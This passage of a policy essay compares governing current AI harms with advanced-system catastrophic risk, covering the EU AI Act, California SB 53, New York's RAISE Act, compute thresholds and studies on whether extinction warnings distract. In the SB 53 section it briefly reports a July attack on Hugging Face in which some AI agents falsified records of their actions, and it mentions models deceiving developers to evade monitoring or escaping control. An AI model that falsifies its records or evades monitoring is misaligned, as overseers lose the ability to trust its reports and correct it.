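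Alexander describes three versions of the charge, in which companies want to make their products sound powerful, distract people from present harm, or win rules that shut out smaller rivals. He calls all three clearly false. Dario Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander adds that such plots would be foolish, and Swoboda and colleagues give a reason: frightening people about AI would probably lead to more regulation.

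Swoboda and colleagues also examine the supposed effects of these warnings. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements restricted them from warning officials about safety risks. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would be unlikely to impose such restrictions.

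This evidence answers the charge of insincerity better than the concern about who benefits. Even if Amodei has feared superintelligence for years, his warnings could still help Anthropic obtain a licensing rule that a start-up couldn't afford to follow. The effect depends on the rule. Richards and colleagues worry, for example, that limits on releasing open models could make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent. That is a reason to examine whether each proposal protects large companies, but it doesn't show that the danger from superintelligence is small.

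Both sides also include people with interests at stake. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he said that AI's current problems deserved full attention, and Yann LeCun, who isn't worried about extinction, runs a $3 billion AI company. On the other side, Risto Uuk, who helped write the reply by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter calling for a pause. Price advises ignoring attacks on people's motives unless they affect the credibility of what those people say.

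### How current systems could lead to catastrophe

So far, the case for current systems has mostly accepted that the worst outcomes come from advanced ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen challenge that assumption using the idea of an existential risk factor, a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, even if it couldn't cause one alone. War between great powers is a standard example, because it could push countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several ways in which the AI of 2022 could play a similar role:

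- **Public information:** social media algorithms promote content that makes people angry, which deepens political division. Legislatures then find it harder to agree, and fewer people trust health advice in a pandemic.
- **International rivalry:** countries race to lead in AI, which raises tension between nuclear powers and encourages developers to neglect safety in later systems.
- **Surveillance:** a government uses AI to watch its opponents so closely that nobody can remove it. If such a regime became worldwide and permanent, it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

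A risk factor can matter a great deal without causing the original danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a severe pandemic in the next decade and a 2 percent chance that such a pandemic becomes a global catastrophe, for an overall risk of 0.2 percent. If false information spread by AI weakens the response and doubles the second figure, the overall risk rises to 0.4 percent, even though AI had nothing to do with the virus. But AI could also speed up vaccine development. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen largely leave such benefits aside, so they show how current AI might raise existential risk, but not that it does so overall.

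Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further and describes a whole catastrophe that builds up gradually. What she calls a decisive catastrophe comes from a single event, such as a superintelligence escaping control. An accumulative one develops in stages:

1. Different AI systems cause limited harm in different parts of society.
2. The harm spreads through connections between markets, governments and infrastructure.
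3. The problems make each other worse, and society becomes less able to recover from each new one.
4. A shock that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has destroyed nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to know what to believe, and surveillance has weakened trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and disinformation makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

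One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from Covid within a few years, and connections can help with recovery as well as spread damage. She doesn't estimate how likely an accumulative catastrophe is, and says that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations.

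Her scenario also depends on AI well beyond the systems in use when she wrote it. In her version of 2040, AI maintains and improves itself, and laboratories with little expertise use it to design deadlier pathogens. A gradual catastrophe could therefore come from advanced AI rather than current systems. Less advanced systems could also cause a sudden catastrophe. Richards and colleagues warn that a flawed, fairly simple AI in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions.

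| | Sudden catastrophe | Gradual catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Current systems** | A simple program launches nuclear weapons by mistake | Surveillance and polarisation weaken governments over decades |
| **Advanced systems** | A superintelligence escapes human control | Widespread automation and AI cyberattacks lead to collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario |

Any policy that divides systems by capability alone has a serious problem, because a regulator who looked only at the most capable models would miss both dangers in the first row. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development and separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread between banks. Qiao and colleagues set priorities by urgency and by how severe and irreversible the consequences could be. On that basis, a fast-spreading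 scam needs a quick response, slow effects on jobs need long-term monitoring, and a system that could cause irreversible harm needs testing before anyone deploys it.

Müller and Spielkamp suggest that violations of human rights could erode democracy, which would prevent cooperation and leave humanity unable to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals, but acknowledge that it needs more research. This argument lacks some of the advantages of the other arguments for putting current systems first, because nobody can be certain that a biased algorithm will contribute to a collapse decades later, and no regulator could easily check whether fixing it had helped. If each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. That could still justify action because a collapse would be so severe,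 but the same reasoning applies to an unlikely disaster from advanced AI.

Other critics note that every route to disaster involves human failings, such as carelessness or greed, and conclude that correcting these in today's AI industry would make later systems safe too. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting them would reduce many serious risks, but reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

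### What African governments put first

Governments with little money to spare face a harder choice, because both kinds of AI safety compete with electricity and health care for funding. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and other public statements by African governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union. They rated how much attention each strategy gave to economic development and to safety. All 14 scored high on development, but only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six scored low.

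When governments did discuss safety, they focused on problems such as disinformation, privacy and bias. They said little about what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, including the concentration of power and advanced systems with harmful goals. The study measures what governments say, which may differ from what they do. What a government says can also be inconsistent. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, but its leaders' statements scored low.

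Some people defend these priorities by treating AI safety as a luxury that a country can afford only after it has met basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan reply that much of the danger has already arrived. Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. African countries are also already becoming dependent on foreign technology, which may be hard to reverse.

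The other reply is that politics partly creates the conflict between safety and growth. Large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent, and optimistic talk about AI makes safety look like an obstacle. This is plausible, but the conflict would remain whoever set the agenda, because an official who spends the day checking an AI system can't spend it connecting a village to the electricity grid.

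The reply about present danger works better for current systems than for advanced ones. An African government can regulate how a local bank or political party uses AI, but it has almost no control over how an American or Chinese company trains its next model. Iluobe and Selvan report that Africa produces less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning and large language models, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Such a government might reasonably spend most of its effort on current systems. It would still depend on foreign governments to control advanced ones, and on safety tests that don't reliably work in African conditions, according to research Iluobe and Selvan cite.

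## How laws divide advanced from current systems

A legislature that wants to govern advanced systems first needs a test for "advanced" that companies can apply to their own models. Most such laws use a compute threshold and place duties on the company that trains the model, regardless of what its customers later do with it. Rules for current systems usually depend on how the system is used. An employer who screens job applicants with software, for example, takes on duties even if the software is simple, because hiring matters so much to people.

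Rules on capability and rules on use can both apply to one product. If a developer trains a very large model and another company builds a loan-approval tool on it, the developer has to test the model for dangerous abilities, and the other company has to check the tool for errors and bias. The model that scored benefit claims in the Netherlands would fall only under rules on use, and a huge model that is never released would fall only under rules on capability.

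### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model shouldn't be classified this way.

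Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI according to their risk, as Fry (2025) describes in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include hiring, education, essential public services, policing and border control. Before selling a system for one of these, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. Organisations that use the system must monitor it and report serious malfunctions, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Most other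 uses carry light transparency duties or none.

Governments adopted this style of regulation in the 1990s as a way of setting priorities, because regulators had too little time and money to inspect everything. Fry objects that nobody can calculate the probability of some harms from AI, and that officials tend to neglect marginalised groups when choosing which risks count. The first objection applies at least as strongly to advanced models, since experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ more than a thousandfold.

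Rules on use also have gaps. The Dutch model would count as high-risk today because it learned from past cases and officials used it to decide on benefits. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

### Why Europe delayed its rules on high-risk uses

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review, the amendment delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

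Under the original timetable, duties for developers of the most advanced models were to begin one year before those for makers of hiring software. The gap is now 28 months. From the dates alone, a reader might conclude that Europe had decided to put advanced systems first.

The stated reasons for changing the AI Act concern compliance and enforcement, and none depends on how bad the worst case from an advanced model might be. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the aims as simplifying the Act, reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged problems in implementing it. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) likewise presents the changes as help for companies that have to comply. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that many countries had not yet chosen the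 authorities to enforce the rules.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that negotiators exempted machinery from part of the Act after pressure from the German chancellor. It calls the negotiators' agreement the first significant rollback of EU digital regulation.

The Omnibus also added a strict rule for current systems. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to test an advanced model. The ban took effect about four months after the Omnibus did, and its adoption strongly suggests that legislators did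 not think present harms could wait.

The most likely explanation for the order is administrative. Only a few companies train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and one office in Brussels can supervise them. The high-risk rules need technical standards for many kinds of product and trained authorities in 27 countries. A government that starts with what is easiest to administer will often regulate advanced models first, without having judged them more important.

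If faulty software rejects a job applicant in 2027, European data protection and discrimination laws will still apply, but the applicant may have to discover the error before relying on these laws. The AI Act would have required the provider to look for such errors before selling the software.

### California's law and its first hard case

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals only with advanced models. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must:

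- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report such dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far below the million deaths that many researchers mean by a catastrophe. But the harm must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without real human oversight, or from a model escaping control. A biased hiring model would therefore not meet the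 definition, however many people it harmed.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, and it lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report that Scott Singer led and Ziosi co-wrote, describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies write their own safety plans because they hold much of the expertise, and public bodies then check their claims. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

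Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both bills, considers the narrower coverage a mistake.

The definitions in SB 53 help explain the result. Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which is closer to what happened, since some agents falsified records of their actions. But that clause applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law therefore requires evidence mainly after serious harm, although evidence of near misses would be more useful to a government trying to prevent that harm. Ziosi and colleagues also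 want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York's stricter deadlines

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed covered developers based on their computation costs. Legislators later agreed to use the $500 million revenue test instead, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the bill close to California's law.

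Some differences remain. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but has no protection for whistleblowers. Large developers must register with the state's financial regulator and help pay for enforcement, and the regulator can write further rules. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens have no right to sue over violations (New York State Senate, *Section 1427 Violations*, 2026).

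New York Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's new AI oversight office only in September, and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened in November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

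### South Korea's combined law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers both capability and use, like the EU's. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for handling safety incidents. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" uses, including medical care, hiring, loans and the supply of energy and water. Companies must manage the risks of such systems, keep a person in charge and be able to explain important results.

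South Korea has put both kinds of rule into force sooner than the EU, but with much weaker penalties. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised companies at least a year before it would impose any.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation | August 2025 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
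| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Use in hiring, credit, policing and similar areas | December 2027 or August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea, advanced models | At least 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | 30 million won |
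| South Korea, high-impact uses | Use in health care, hiring, loans and similar areas | January 2026 | 30 million won |

For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine for breaking the rules on advanced models is $300 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A law can single out advanced systems and still give their developers little financial reason to obey. In both US states, the main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A new company with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold and have some of the duties without facing those fines.

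### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress could pre-empt the state laws by replacing them with a federal law or forbidding states to regulate the subject. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for measures, including possible lawsuits, against what it described as excessive state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override these laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

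In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft AI bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. In return, it would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is more outside checking than California or New York requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

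The draft's effect on rules for current systems is less clear. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the freeze as covering state laws on AI development, which might leave states free to regulate use. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a freeze on consumer protections and says House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

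Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in late October that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law and that Colorado's law was being contested in court. The frontier laws in California and New York therefore still stand in December 2026. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. If Congress pre-empted it without requiring the audits, the country would lose most of its binding rules aimed specifically at advanced models.

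### Why a fixed compute threshold goes stale

A developer can estimate the computation for training a language model with a simple formula:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses for each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each piece of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with a modest amount of further training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

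Results like this are possible because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. By the estimates that Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If it falls by a factor of *k* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *f* is

$$t = \frac{\log f}{\log k}$$

If a dangerous ability takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, a tenfold fall in that requirement would bring it to the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, and a hundredfold fall would bring it to the EU's.

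| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

After that, a developer could train a model with the ability without triggering the threshold's requirements. At the fastest rate, training such a model would fall below California's threshold in less time than many legislatures take to pass a bill.

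Developers can also improve a model without adding to the training computation that laws count. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs for longer before answering, and none of that computation counts as training. A developer might instead train a smaller model on a larger model's answers. SB 53 counts the computation used for a model's original training and later changes, but doesn't mention the computation that went into the larger model.

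A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because companies keep buying more chips. When EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ operations in late 2023, only a few models were near it. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. A threshold can thus cover a growing number of ordinary models while models with dangerous abilities fall below it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify them and whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply. Only the legislature can then change the law. Lawmakers might keep up if the computation needed for an ability falls 3-fold between reviews, but if it falls 60-fold, the threshold would be badly out of date by the time they revised it.

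The review also has to serve two conflicting purposes. SB 53 directs the department to keep the definition focused on frontier models, which means raising the threshold as the largest models grow. But controlling a particular dangerous ability means lowering the threshold as training a model with that ability takes less compute. The legislature recognized part of this problem, finding that models behind the frontier may someday pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

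### The argument over thresholds since 2024

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these laws in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and methods were already allowing small new models to outperform much larger old ones, so a threshold based on past models would often miss dangerous new ones. Hooker suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

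Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that computation is a crude guide to risk but thought it the best first filter available, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and using it spares the many companies that don't build large models from scrutiny. They wanted regulators to use it to choose which models to examine, and to decide on precautions only after testing what those models can do.

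Events since then have supported Hooker's factual claims. DeepSeek's model is one example, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than the weaker GPT-4.5.

Lawmakers have nevertheless mostly followed Heim and Koessler. In Europe and California, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must assess it, and the precautions depend on what the developer finds. Wrongly including a harmless model therefore mostly means some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous one is much worse. The EU's law is better designed for that problem than California's because the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, although it has to notice the model in time.

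### From the frontier to everyday use

Models are getting cheaper to run as well as to train. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. Some prices have fallen much faster. Epoch AI found that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

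These prices cover passing tests, and a business also pays to install a system and check its work. But they affect who can afford an ability. When only a few companies can train a model that finds serious software flaws, a government can supervise those companies. A few years later, thousands of firms and criminals may run an equally good model, perhaps one below every threshold. The government then has to regulate what people do with it, through laws on computer crime, product safety and the duties of hospitals and banks.

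The EU's ban on nudification apps depends on what a system produces, so it applies however little computation the system needed. Making a convincing fake of a real person once took skill and specialised software, but by the end of 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for one. Because advanced abilities come into everyday use so quickly, a government that neglects the rules for that use will be unprepared for systems it once treated as a priority.

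Rules on how AI is used work less well when one person could do enormous harm. A court can fine a company for selling a nudification app and order it to stop, but punishing someone who has used a cheap model to start a pandemic would come too late to prevent the harm. The best time to prepare for abilities like that may be the years when only a few developers have models with them.

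## Whether the two aims compete and how to divide effort

The fifth premise, that effort is limited and some things must have priority, applies more to officials' time than to public concern. A voter who starts to worry about extinction can still worry about fraud. Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often have both officials' time and public concern in mind. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, argues that such talk diverts policy attention and funding towards rules that nobody can design until the feared systems exist.

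### Whether one worry crowds out another

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about AI affects public concern in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

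Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower any rating of immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised one slightly. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

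One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, so the earlier one may well have been due to chance.

Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". But participants in the experiments could rate every harm highly, so the ratings couldn't reveal a trade-off that appears only when people have to choose. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, which might differ from the effect of several years of news coverage.

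In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last.

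This method measures only relative appeal, so one theme must come last even if all six persuade people. What people find compelling in a survey may differ from what gets them to sign a petition. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and they take extinction seriously themselves. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because they think this will create demand for rules that also reduce the worst risks. This is almost the reverse of the distraction charge, since attention to present harms would benefit work on advanced systems. The plan could fail if a campaign about children and chatbots produces a law that covers only that issue.

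Events in 2023 offer rough evidence, beyond surveys, on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's current harms. The warnings made many headlines that spring, but President Biden's executive order on AI in October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. Google searches for prominent critics of those harms, and for their organisations, mostly held steady or rose after the headlines. Britain's AI Safety Summit, by contrast, devoted three of its four sessions on risks to extreme ones, though the organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, because ChatGPT's success was also drawing attention to every AI issue.

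Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said publicly in 2025 that he had been wrong. He no longer saw a distraction effect in individual opinions or among the groups that lobby on AI policy. He said those groups had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

### Legislators, researchers and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not cover institutions' agendas, funding, expertise or regulatory attention. The evidence on these is thinner, and most of it describes a single point in time.

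*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026 mention each of 24 risks, based on a language model's classification. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) applies the same list of risks to reports from 18 state committees on AI.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
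|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 49% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 11% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 16% | about 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 44% |

Federal documents mention dangerous capabilities more often than discrimination, while the state committees wrote far more about discrimination. Both barely mention loss of control, the danger behind many warnings of extinction. In the state reports, these risks seem to have competed for attention more with AI's economic promise than with each other. Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to promote growth, and the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

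Counting mentions can't show that one subject displaced another, because a document can discuss both. The federal set includes proposals that never became law and omits general laws on subjects such as discrimination and banking, so it probably understates the attention current harms receive.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work labelled "safety" is overtaking work labelled "ethics" at mainstream research venues. But only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers it examined, or 1.3 percent, address catastrophic risk. The safety papers mostly describe model behaviour, such as harmful outputs or vulnerability to attacks, and none names Black communities among the people affected. If safety research is crowding out ethics research, work explicitly about catastrophe has gained little from it. The 1.3 percent figure may understate the amount of relevant work, though, because research on making models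 follow instructions could help prevent a loss of control without mentioning it.

Researchers can't easily switch between AI ethics and AI safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds some overlap, but ethics papers concentrate on bias, fairness, labour and the environment, while safety papers cover separate technical subjects, such as working out what happens inside a model or making it forget dangerous knowledge. A funder who moved money from one field to the other might wait years for enough people with the right training.

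Funding figures depend heavily on which funders are included. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, said it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable funding. The European AI & Society Fund has granted €13.6 million to public interest groups since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Work on present harms looks much better funded in *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), which counts half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance.

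These sums aren't evidence that money moved from one aim to the other. Some of the money for AI safety might otherwise have gone to causes outside AI. The Next Web reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, joined it to work on global public health and was at first sceptical of its interest in AI.

The clearest shortage is of government staff. Berger said that government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep staff. They probably compete for staff mainly with AI companies, which can pay much more, rather than with the agencies that police hiring or credit. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk uses but not those on advanced models, though nobody seems to have moved inspectors from one to the other.

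The fifth premise is therefore most likely to hold within a single institution with a fixed budget. A consumer protection agency that hires a virologist has one fewer post for an expert on credit scoring, even if public alarm about AI is increasing total funding.

### Measures that serve both aims

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, say that regulators should govern both current and advanced AI. The three law professors argue that many rules for today's systems are also first steps towards governing later ones. For example, red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both that the model produces abuse and that it contains dangerous information. Legislators can also amend an existing law to meet a new threat more easily than they can write a new one.

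Some of the most popular proposals could serve both aims, but only if legislators get the details right.

| Measure | Use for current systems | Use for advanced systems | Condition for serving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals new kinds of fraud and wrongful decisions | Reveals near misses with autonomous agents | The law counts both as incidents |
| Outside audits | Find bias and frequent errors | Check claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards | Auditors have both kinds of expertise |
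| Liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Encourages testing before release | The company could pay for the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes defects that a company hides | Exposes warnings that a company ignores | The law protects both kinds of report |

California's SB 53 fails the first condition because its definitions leave out both biased hiring models and incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Rewriting the definitions would take little work, but a broader reporting system would still need some people who can recognise a pattern of discrimination and others who can read the logs of a misbehaving agent.

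Liability discourages ordinary carelessness much better than it discourages risking a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion builds a system with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss to society is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $5 billion. If the same company sells a lending tool that does $50 million of damage, it can pay in full. Legislators could require insurance, but insurers also have limited assets.

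Other measures mainly serve one aim. A right to appeal against automated decisions would have helped Robodebt's victims but would not stop an AI from copying itself to another server. Protecting a model's weights from theft matters a great deal if the model could help make a biological weapon, but it doesn't help a job applicant whom the model unfairly rejects. Even Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses of AI need their own rules, so an agency that pursues both aims still has to decide how many people to assign to each.

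### Where the aims conflict

More money wouldn't remove every conflict, because some measures reduce one danger but increase another. Open-weight models are the best example. Tokson and colleagues suggest that laws against immediate harms might discourage open-source development, which they see as an advantage because such models are hard to regulate. Richards and colleagues see the same effect as a danger.

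A company that monitors users closely is more likely to notice someone trying to make a weapon, but it also has to examine more of what innocent people type. Strict limits on who sees the records of what users type would reduce the harm to privacy without removing it.

Political bargaining can also set the two aims against each other. The bipartisan House draft from June, for example, offers audits of leading AI companies in return for a freeze on some state laws. Someone who cares only about catastrophe might accept that exchange, but someone trying to protect tenants or job applicants could lose state protections and gain little from the audits. Even when neither side's measure conflicts with the other side's aims, legislators may trade one away to get the other.

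### Dividing ten units of effort

A simple example shows how the best division depends on tractability as well as the size of the harms. Suppose a government has ten units of effort, perhaps ten teams of officials. The expected loss from advanced systems is 10 and the expected loss from current systems is 1. Each harm shrinks exponentially as the government works on it. If *x* units go to advanced systems and the rest to current ones, the harm that remains is

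$$10\,e^{-ax} + e^{-0.2(10-x)}$$

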